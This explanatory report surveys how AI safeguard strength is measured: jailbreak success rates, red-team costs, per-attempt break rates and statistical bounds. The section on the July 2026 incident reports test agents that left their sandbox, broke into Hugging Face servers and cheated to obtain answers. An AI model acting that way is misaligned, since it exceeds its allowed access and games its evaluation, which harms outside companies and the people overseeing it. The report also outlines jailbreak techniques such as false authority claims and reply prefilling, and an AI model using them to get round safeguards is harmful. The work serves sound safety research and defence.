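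Attackers don't need to modify the weights if the built-in safeguards are weak enough. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, for the safety research organisation FAR.AI, using only prompts sent through DeepSeek's official service. The model refused every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But a jailbreak posted on social media for an older DeepSeek model worked unchanged on 100 per cent of the harmful requests, after about 15 minutes' effort. They also devised two attacks of their own. One used a false claim of authority and took 45 minutes, and the other planted the start of the model's reply and took 150 minutes. Each succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time.

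Jailbreaks sometimes make a model less competent, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken. Attackers could therefore get almost everything the model could do without safeguards. The success rates show that this model's safeguards add almost no protection against a patient amateur, so the estimate of risk has to be based on what the model can do. The rates don't measure how much closer the answers would bring anyone to a working weapon. DeepSeek could block the public jailbreak on its own service, but it can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

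Few developers of open-weight models seem to test for this in advance. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. Experts increasingly favour making such tests routine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats testing under malicious fine-tuning as a requirement of any worst-case assessment of open weights, though it adds that nobody yet knows how to do this rigorously. Tse and colleagues, in a framework from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, call it a necessary step. They also describe a more cautious order of release that Z.AI used for GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through Z.AI's service, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety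 evaluations.

### Reporting both results

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, which FAR.AI published, argues that companies should report both how often a model refuses with its safeguards on and what it can do with them removed. Readers need the refusal rate to judge how likely anyone is to reach the unguarded model's capabilities, and the unguarded results to judge what would happen if the safeguards failed. The paper illustrates this with four models from 2024.

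In that comparison, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with fewer than 15 per cent of dangerous requests about chemistry. Their refusal rates were similar, but o1 scored between 70 and 75 per cent on a test of potentially dangerous chemical knowledge, against 55 per cent for Claude and 45 per cent for Gemini. Of the three, o1 would therefore be the most useful to a thief who stole the weights. GPT-4o knew about as much as o1 but complied with half of the dangerous requests. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated knowledge from questions innocent enough to get past them. They acknowledge that the cut-offs they used to rate the models were arbitrary. Low compliance with requests made without a jailbreak is also weak evidence about determined attackers, as the DeepSeek test shows.

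A company may reasonably worry that publishing detailed scores for a model without safeguards would show attackers which model is most worth breaking. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* proposes a minimum that largely avoids this problem, under which companies would state whether a model exceeds a preset danger level and let government institutes test it without safeguards. The British and American institutes had roughly this kind of access for their assessment of Kimi K3, which included tests of closed American models with safeguards disabled. The best of these models were much more capable than Kimi K3, reaching 28.5 of the 32 steps on average. But the public gets them with safeguards on, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so comparing the models' risks requires looking at both capability and safeguards.

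### When the test does the damage

Running a capable model without its safeguards can itself cause harm. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of this kind. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company wanted to know what its models could do, so it left out some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. The test asked the models to exploit flaws in software and retrieve hidden answers. The test was very hard, and 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

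Agents that were stuck on these tasks got out of their isolated environment and reached the internet. Although they were supposed to work separately, they shared what they found and began looking for solutions on other companies' systems. At Hugging Face they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data and credentials. An unreleased research model did most of this. Nobody had told it to attack Hugging Face, and the attack didn't raise its score. Many of the agents had already obtained the expected answers by cheating, so the score was no longer a good measure of their ability.

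Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, OpenAI's own security alerts prompted the investigation that traced it to the test. One OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp what it meant. OpenAI later found that its monitoring system, had it been running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It also found that the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. Infosecurity Magazine, which covered OpenAI's response in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026), also reported that Anthropic's Claude had escaped from testing and breached three companies.

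OpenAI paused some work that involved running code or using the internet, and by late August it was slowly resuming parts of that work under new rules. The company now monitors the written reasoning of any model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For GPT-6 Astra-class models, the monitoring covers all tool use. OpenAI also uses simulated attacks to continually check that its test environments stay isolated. When the most serious kind of alert goes off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

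Monitoring of this kind needn't spoil the measurement, because a model can show its full ability while someone watches. Restoring ChatGPT's standing instructions might, since they could make the model hold back on the task. Cutting the model off from the internet is a harder compromise, because real attackers would give their model access. Wallace and colleagues say that browsing substantially raises scores on tests of biological risk, so a test without it may set the upper bound too low.

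## How the strength of a safeguard is measured

Testers usually measure how well safeguards hold by the attack success rate. Some define it as the share of attempts that work, others as the share of harmful requests that an attacker eventually gets answered, and the two can differ enormously.

Suppose two models are each tested with 1,000 harmful requests. Any request sent to model A has a 10 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards on each attempt. With model B, 100 of the requests always get past and the other 900 never do. If testers send each request once, both models score about 10 per cent. If testers send each request 50 times and count any success, model A's safeguards fail on about 99.5 per cent of requests, because the chance that they block a request all 50 times is 0.9 to the 50th power, or about 0.5 per cent. Model B's safeguards still fail on 10 per cent.

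The two models also need different fixes. Model B's developer can look for what the 100 bad requests have in common. Model A will answer almost anything if a user keeps trying, so its developer might do better to limit retries or watch for accounts that keep sending the same refused request. A developer can't find out which kind of model it has from a test that tries each request only once.

Repeating a plain request many times can work almost as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, took 160 requests from an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods and sent them unaltered to Llama 2, an older open-weight model. In the earlier study, 31 per cent of the requests had succeeded on a single try. With 50 tries each and a setting that makes replies more random, 83 per cent succeeded at least once. The best of the 17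 methods had scored 88 per cent, also with about 50 tries, although the two studies used different judges to decide what counted as a success.

The judge, which is whatever decides if a reply counts as a success, can matter even more than the number of tries. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models. Attacks that put the request into a language with little training data succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time when a program judged the replies by keywords, but 2.7 per cent of the time when another language model judged them against a published scoring guide. A keyword check can easily mistake a confused or irrelevant reply for a success. The team also reversed the ranking of two attacks just by changing the number and arrangement of attempts.

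Most attacks have adjustable settings, such as the number of conversation rounds, but researchers often publish a success rate for only one or a few combinations. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, found that success rates vary substantially with these settings. They want researchers to report that variation, as well as what an attack's variants achieve together. This is closer to what a defender needs to know, since an attacker can try every setting and keep the best.

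### Hours, queries and computing

Testers can instead measure how much work a successful attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute does this by timing its own experts. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, the head of its red team compared two models released six months apart (Davies, 2025). The team needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and more than seven hours for the second. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published the same month, puts the increase at 40-fold for biological misuse, apparently based on the same two models. The team had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the team had recently got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

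The times of ten minutes, seven hours and six hours aren't comparable enough to show a trend. The seven hours were for biology and the six for hacking, and developers don't protect all subjects equally. Davies described one model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other kinds of harm. The latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. The attackers also change. The team broke the first model in ten minutes partly because it already knew a public attack that worked, and its methods have grown more sophisticated as defences have improved. Davies called time a "pretty rough metric", which seems right. But it still shows differences between these models that a success rate would miss, because the team eventually broke all of them and each would score 100 per cent.

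The talk also cited data from a Gray Swan competition, in which a model's score on a hard science benchmark explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in its resistance to attack. This gives little support to the common hope that models will become harder to fool as they get smarter. Davies attributed most of the improvement in resistance to companies' deliberate investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers.

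Counting queries is easier to reproduce than timing experts, but it ignores that some queries take more computing than others. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead measures computing in floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic. One pass through a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token of text. The researchers add up the operations used by the target model, any model that helps write the attack, and the judge. They plot the share of requests broken so far against the average computing used. From this curve they take the amount of computing at which half the requests have been broken, and the average efficiency, which is how much the risk rises per unit of computing.

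One study tested ten open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, using three kinds of attack and at most ten queries per request. The first fills in ready-made templates, the second has a model rewrite the prompt after each failure, and the third uses the target's internal workings to search for text that weakens its refusals. The template attack broke the smallest version of the Qwen2.5 model on 99 per cent of requests and the largest on 94 per cent, which makes them look about equally weak. But from the smallest version to the largest, the computing needed to break half the requests rose 2.8-fold with templates and 20-fold with the internal search, so a sensible attacker would use the templates.

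Much of that 20-fold rise comes from the larger model's size. It has 14 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes about 14 times as much computing, whether or not it refuses more firmly. When a model runs on a company's servers, the company does that computing and the attacker pays the listed price. The measure also omits the time spent inventing the templates. It works best for comparing models of the same size, and even then a single number is not enough. Safety training somewhat increased the computing needed to break one 4-billion-parameter model with the two attacks that use less computing, but it also raised the internal search's success rate from 36 to 67 per cent of requests.

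### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI put a price in dollars on breaking the safeguards of four leading closed models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, built their attacks from 67 techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. They sorted these into four classes:

- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request itself, for example inside a fictional document
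- 21 augmentations, which add persuasion, such as a false claim of authority
- 17 transformations, which disguise the content, for example by encoding it
- 6 follow-ups, which are fixed messages sent after the model's first reply

These combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work.

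The researchers tested the attacks with a set of 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were requests for technical information with little legitimate use, and the other half stated a harmful aim more openly. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it if it worked on fewer than four. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 more requests, dropped those that worked on fewer than half, and tried the rest on the full 72. An attack that worked on at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests (75 per cent) counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

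Three automated graders checked whether each reply complied, whether it was relevant, and how much of a checklist of harmful content it contained. A reply counted as a jailbreak only if it passed all three. On 600 replies that the researchers labelled by hand, the graders missed 23.6 per cent of successful jailbreaks and wrongly passed 2.3 per cent of failed attempts, so the jailbreak counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

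| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Spending per jailbreak found at random | Modelled cost of finding one, median domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $164 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $393 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |

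In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak for either model in the weaker pair. Expert guidance found none for Grok 4.5, although it had found ten for the earlier Grok 4.3. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that an attack costing $58 drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. If that attack was meant to be universal in each domain, the claim conflicts with the technical results for biology.

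The $58 is what FAR.AI spent on random search against Grok 4.5, divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. A real attacker may need only one, so Timm's team also modelled somebody who works through the attacks in random order and stops at the first reliable one:

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N ÷ W) × R

Here c is the average price of sending one request. The attacker tests every candidate on eight requests, and a share s of the candidates does well enough to get a full test of 103 requests, the number needed to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, a jailbreak that works 85 per cent of the time from one that works 75 per cent of the time. N is the number of candidates, and W is the sum of their estimated chances of passing both tests. If N were 1,000 and W were 10, the attacker would go through 100 candidates on average to find one that passed both. R raises the cost when the successful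 jailbreaks resemble one another, because ten versions of one trick expose fewer weaknesses than ten different tricks.

The two ways of calculating cost can give conflicting results. Measured by spending per jailbreak found, Grok 4.5's weakest domain was cyber, at $24. In the model of a single attacker, cyber cost $206, more than any other domain in which Grok 4.5 was jailbroken, and chemistry was cheapest at $102. One possible reason is that many of the cyber jailbreaks were variations on the same idea. The launch post's comparison of $58 with $14,000 mixes the two calculations. Using the modelled cost for both, the gap in the median domain is still at least 87-fold.

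When the search found nothing, W was effectively zero and the formula gave an infinite cost, so the researchers replaced W with 3. If a pool of attacks contained three successes on average, the chance of finding none would be about 5 per cent. Finding none therefore let them be 95 per cent confident that the true average was below three. On that basis, an attacker would have to go through at least N/3 candidates on average to find a success, which they price at $14,200.

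That number is the same for all 12 combinations of model and domain where the search found nothing, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is stronger than Grok 4.5 in biology. It also grows with the number of attacks tried, so it partly measures how long FAR.AI searched. It is a lower bound on an average, so a lucky attacker could spend far less, even though Timm and colleagues write that an attacker "will have to spend at least" this much.

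All the dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit and uses it without much thought. A skilled person does much better. On Grok 4.5, about 6 per cent of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77 per cent of the expert's, which weren't tailored to any particular model. FAR.AI also left out all methods that adjust the attack based on a model's replies, mainly because of the expense. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. Adaptive methods are particularly useful against the best-defended models, so the results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are a poor guide to how those models would fare against the attackers most likely to break them. FAR.AI presents the test as a minimum standard. Since two competitors withstood the same attacks, failing it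 is strong evidence of weak safeguards, but passing it is much weaker evidence of strong ones.

### Chance per attempt, and why the rankings don't combine

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests, covers newer models and reports the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards. In early December 2026, the figure for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9, 3.3 and 6.2 per cent respectively. The tests include single messages and longer conversations, and Gray Swan keeps the requests private so that developers can't train on them. In a separate public contest of 24 models in November, 0.3 per cent of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 11.4 per cent against the least resistant.

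The problem of models A and B also applies to these low rates. If every chemical request had the same 1.4 per cent chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra on each independent try, about half of the requests would succeed within 50 tries. If a few requests always worked and the rest never did, the share that succeeded would stay at 1.4 per cent. The headline rate is consistent with either case, or with anything between them, so the ranking of two models could change once attackers can keep trying.

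These results can't be combined into one ranking of safeguards, because there is no way to convert between expert hours, arithmetic operations, dollars and chances per attempt. Even a common unit wouldn't help much, because the exercises count different events. Gray Swan counts a single bad answer as a break, while FAR.AI requires one technique to work on three quarters of a domain's requests. The UK institute's attackers adapt to the model, unlike FAR.AI's. The models differ too, as FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July and Gray Swan's newest results are for its successors. FAR.AI's count of 0 universal jailbreaks and Gray Swan's 2.3 per cent break rate therefore don't show that OpenAI's safeguards got worse.

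Two results from the same week in July 2026 could easily mislead readers, because they seem to conflict but use different measures. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that researchers at the technology company Cisco had got biological weapons information out of major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates as high as 88 per cent. Two days later, FAR.AI reported that random search had found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models. Both findings can be correct. A chatbot that gives a few dangerous answers is not fully resistant, but there may still be no single technique that works on 75 per cent of requests. FAR.AI also sent only one message and at most some scripted follow-ups, which gave its attacks less opportunity to succeed than a conversation would.

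### When success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and her co-authors, who work at Microsoft, treat a success rate as an estimate, like the survival rate in a medical trial. Comparing two success rates makes sense only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each estimate is accurate.

Their main example of breaking the first condition is a study that reported an 89 per cent success rate for its own method and 31 per cent for a rival method. Its researchers had generated 392 replies per request with their own method, varying the model's settings, and picked the most promising, but had generated only one with the rival method. A request with a 1 per cent chance of success per try has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. This is like comparing two-year survival with a new drug to three-year survival with an old one, and a larger sample wouldn't fix the problem.

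The second condition can fail because the requests aren't really harmful. The 160 requests that Chouldechova's team reused included one for tips on using adult dating apps, and a model that answers it has hardly failed a safety test. The judge can also go wrong in ways that favour one model. The rate that testers should expect to observe is

observed rate = h × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

where h is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Take two models that both truly break half the time, and a judge that is right about 80 per cent of the replies from each. If the judge has h = 0.9 and f = 0.3 on one model's replies, it will report a rate of 60 per cent. If it has h = 0.76 and f = 0.16 on the other's, it will report 46 per cent. The models are equally safe, the judge is equally accurate on both, and one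 still looks much worse.

Comparisons between models are most trustworthy within one exercise that uses the same requests, number of tries and rule for success, and that checks the graders' errors separately for each model. FAR.AI's exercise comes fairly close. Its graders missed 24.7 per cent of real successes against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0 per cent against Grok 4.3, the earlier version of Grok used for this check. That difference is too small to explain the large gaps in the leaderboard. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, has proposed testing each system with and without attacks, using identical graders, and reporting the drop as a "resilience gap". This helps to separate the effect of the attacks from the model's ordinary behaviour. However, it doesn't make results comparable across exercises that use different attacks, and a model that already fails without an attack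 has less room to get worse.

Biology is probably the area where developers have invested most in safeguards, but *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether those safeguards work or how they compare across models.

### The cost of refusing harmless requests

All 360 of FAR.AI's requests are harmful, so a system that refused everything would get a perfect result. When the researchers sent the requests without any jailbreak, Claude Fable 5's service blocked every one before the model replied. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked only 2.8 per cent of the technical chemistry requests at that stage, but the model declined to help with the rest, so neither system provided any harmful help in chemistry. Because the test included no harmless questions, it doesn't show whether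 Claude Fable 5's filter would block those too.

Strict filters can block a lot of legitimate work. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* included 61 routine research tasks, adapted from published studies, and 46 fictional projects that concealed a biological hazard. Across 16 combinations of a model and the software running it, refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on the hazardous ones. If a model refuses most of a biologist's ordinary tasks, the biologist will probably switch to another model, possibly one with weaker safeguards.

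SecureBio publishes scores for both sides of this trade-off. Its BioTIER test contains 542 prompts written by specialists, in three tiers: topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict, risky topics that verified researchers should be able to ask about, and biology that should be open to everyone. The two scores are the share of hazardous prompts that a model refuses and the share of harmless prompts that it answers. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows one Anthropic model's score on harmless prompts rising from about 37 to 57 per cent in early November, so an attack success rate measured for that model in October may be out of date. A fair comparison of two safeguards therefore needs both scores for each system, measured on the same version of that system and at about the same time.

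## What can be concluded when no failure is found

Suppose testers send a model 3,000 harmful requests and it refuses every one. The model may never fail, or it may fail so rarely that none of the 3,000 requests caused a failure. A calculation called the rule of three shows how high the failure rate could still be.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that any one request gets a harmful answer. If the requests are independent trials, the chance that n of them produce no failure at all is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Statisticians usually look for the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

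(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For 3,000 trials, that is 0.1 per cent. A model with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95 per cent of 3,000-trial tests. FAR.AI used the same reasoning to put a minimum price on the jailbreaks its search did not find.

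A failure rate of 0.1 per cent gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. The chance of at least one success is 63 per cent in 1,000 tries (1 − 0.999^1000) and 95 per cent in 3,000. A larger test doesn't remove this problem, because an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did still has a 95 per cent chance of success if the true failure rate is at the 95 per cent upper confidence bound. To bring that chance down to 1 per cent, the testers would need about 300 times as many clean trials as the attacker has attempts.

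Medical researchers have long used the rule when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and says that regulators require it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who read that a drug caused "no serious adverse effects" to check how thoroughly anyone looked for them, how many patients took part and for how long.

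*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI benchmarks. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, can show at best that the failure rate is below 0.57 per cent. A model that fails on one request in 100 would pass all 520 only 0.5 per cent of the time, so a clean result is good evidence against a failure that common. A model that fails on one in 1,000 would pass 59 per cent of the time. Kaur concludes that such benchmarks are far too small for rare failures but work for common ones, so critics who call them nearly worthless go too far.

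Kaur also calculates that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. If the question is whether a model fails 1 per cent of the time or half as often, testers would expect about five failures in 520 requests at the higher rate, so seeing only one, like seeing none, is evidence for the lower rate. But this reasoning applies only to how often the model fails. If the harm is serious enough, one useful answer matters however rare it is, and Kaur notes that a reproducible failure proves the model is capable of it, which no number of refusals can disprove.

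### How attackers break the assumptions

The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent, the testers draw them from the same distribution as real attacks, and the system stays the same. Attackers have reason to break all three conditions.

Even ordinary benchmarks rarely consist of independent trials. They often contain many requests written from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the average number of requests per template and ρ measures how alike the results within a template are. With 25 requests per template and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 requests carry about as much information as 880 independent ones. If none of them produces a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1 to roughly 0.34 per cent.

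Sampling several replies to each request causes a similar problem. Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 requests and reported that its older model Claude 2 had given a harmful response on four of the requests. Kaur points out that readers can't work out what share of the 1,640 replies was harmful, which users would want to know because they receive individual replies.

Attackers deliberately build on whatever nearly worked, and good red-teamers do the same, so their attempts are not independent. Kaur therefore counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, even if it contains hundreds of prompts. A second trial requires a different person to start again without shared notes. With so few trials, the 3/n shortcut no longer works, but the exact formula does. One unsuccessful campaign shows only that such campaigns succeed less than 95 per cent of the time, and ten independent unsuccessful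 campaigns lower the bound to 26 per cent.

A red-teaming campaign that finds no failure can be strong evidence of robustness if the team is much more likely to break a weak system than a robust one. In Kaur's illustration, a team would break a weak system 90 per cent of the time and a robust one 10 per cent of the time. The team is therefore nine times as likely to find no failure in the robust system as in the weak one. A benchmark might need about 4,400 requests to provide as much evidence about a rare failure. If the team would also break the robust system 85 per cent of the time, finding no failure would be very weak evidence of robustness. Testers can estimate how often the team would break a weak system by having it test a system with known weaknesses. Kaur says that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often the testers' method breaks them.

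The usual 95 per cent bound assumes a plan fixed in advance, so testers who choose each case based on the last, and stop when they have seen enough, also need different statistics. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) treats each new case as a bet against a hypothesis, which controls the error rate no matter when the testers stop. Sometimes 20 observations were enough to reach a conclusion. Passing such an audit shows that a model is robust overall only if the auditor is good enough at finding failures.

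Attackers also don't draw their requests from the testers' list. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 messages that people had sent to chatbots, and found that benchmark requests resembled one another about three times as much as they resembled the real messages. Those messages came mostly from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to measure this. In any case, attackers who study a defence can pick the requests that its testers left out, as researchers have done with many published defences.

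A small change to a request may be enough to get a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make the new versions more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, would give a harmful answer about once in eight million tries, but 28 per cent of the time for one of the rewordings. A tester could therefore see a million refusals of the original wording and still not know that a reworded version would often get a harmful answer.

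An update to the system can introduce a fault that wasn't there during the test. Testers usually work for a fixed period, while an attacker can come back after every update. An attacker can also use the system in ways the testers didn't try, such as connecting it to other tools or continuing a conversation for much longer.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses harmful outputs whose probability may be as low as one in a billion. To establish a bound that low by the rule of three, testers would need three billion trials without a failure.

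Forecasting needs far fewer tests than the rule of three because it uses near misses, which the rule ignores. Two requests may both be refused when tested, although one would succeed once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion. If testers estimate these probabilities for a sample of requests, they can measure how quickly the highest probability rises as the sample grows, and extrapolate to larger samples.

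*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had already reported that, under repeated sampling, the share of problems a model solves at least once often rises along a predictable curve, based on a power law, as the number of attempts increases. This was puzzling because the chance of failing every attempt at any single problem falls exponentially, which is much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explained that the average failure rate falls slowly because a few problems have extremely low chances of success and account for most of the remaining failures once the easier ones are solved. The same pattern appeared in jailbreak attempts on leading models, but Llama 3 8B had no such group of very hard requests and did not follow the power law. A forecast therefore depends on how success rates are distributed among the hardest requests.

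Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, built a forecasting method on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each request's probability p of producing the harmful behaviour into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a more dangerous request. The theory predicts that, for many distributions, the extreme scores fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the score that only one request in 10,000, or one in 90,000, should exceed. They then convert that score back into a probability.

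Suppose the worst request in 100 succeeds once in 10^6 tries and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10^4. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, with a tenfold increase in requests. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase, the worst request in 10,000 should succeed about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. Testers could use this trend to forecast a practical jailbreak without having seen one.

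To check their forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the actual worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent across all the tests. The average error was much larger, at roughly 50-fold, which suggests that some forecasts were very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72 per cent of the time. An underestimate may persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

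These tests mostly measured the probability of one harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that without generating any replies. But a model could give the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test that sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key term. The forecasts of whether at least one request would succeed in more than half of its tries were right 75 per cent of the time.

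Sampling whole replies takes a lot of computation. To reduce the number needed, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations so that harmful replies become more common, sample from this altered version, and then correct for the change. If a harmful reply is 100 times as likely in the altered model, it counts as one hundredth of a reply. Their method matched estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could measure a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies. It requires access to the model's weights, so most outside testers of closed models can't use it. At rates this low, even a few false alarms from the judge could outnumber the real failures.

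Both teams assume that the requests in the test and those after release come from the same source. Jones's team says it studied attackers who don't adapt. Its forecasts of the worst request reached at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test. The researchers expect the method to extend to billions of requests, but going from 1,000 to a billion is an extrapolation of six orders of magnitude. Angell's team reported good forecasts for "unseen" requests, but it had split rewordings of the same 309 questions at random between the test and the deployment set, so few of the unseen requests can have been unlike those in the test. A developer can use such forecasts to estimate what will happen if many more people try the same kinds of attack, but not what will happen when somebody invents a new kind.

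### Estimating what nobody has found

A red team that has found several kinds of failure, and perhaps fixed them, will want to know how likely it is to find another kind. Software testers estimate this with a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published and credited to Alan Turing. They count the types of failure seen exactly once and divide by the number of attempts:

chance that the next attempt shows a new type ≈ types seen once ÷ attempts

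Suppose a red team makes 2,000 attempts and sees eight types of failure exactly once each. The chance that its next attempt shows a new type is about 8 ÷ 2,000, or 0.4 per cent. This is because, if the attempts were shuffled, the last one would show a new type only if no other attempt showed the same type, which is true of eight of the 2,000. At this rate the team should expect to make about 250 more attempts before it sees another new type.

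The formula is of little use when nothing has failed, because it then gives an estimate of zero. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) avoids this problem in fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. It counts the different paths that inputs take through the program, whether or not they cause a crash. In 12 hours of testing an image-reading library, a fuzzer ran 63.6 million inputs and found 447 paths that only one input had taken. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about seven in a million, and the chance of a new crash could be no higher. A red team might similarly count kinds of partial compliance as well as complete failures, but it would have to decide when two replies are of different kinds. If it divided them more finely, more kinds would appear only once and the estimate would rise.

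Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, show that the estimate is slightly too high on average, which is the safer direction for a decision about release. But it can easily be too low in a single test. In one simulation with 25 reports, it was at or above the true value only 53 per cent of the time. They also stress that its meaning depends on who does the sampling. Reports from ordinary users give the chance that a user will meet a new defect, while a fuzzer's results show only what that fuzzer is likely to find. By the same logic, the 0.4 per cent above applies only to that red team's next attempt, and a criminal with a different approach could have a much better chance of success.

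Adaptive search makes the estimate even less reliable. The formula works when each attempt comes from the same fixed distribution, but many fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and make variations on them. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk in this case, because the chance of finding a particular error rises as the search goes on. An engineer who trusted them might stop even though reaching the target risk would take orders of magnitude more testing. The same could happen to a red team that spends a week on variations of one successful trick. Few failures would look unique, so the estimate would be low, but the next person to try a different trick might find several new types in an afternoon.

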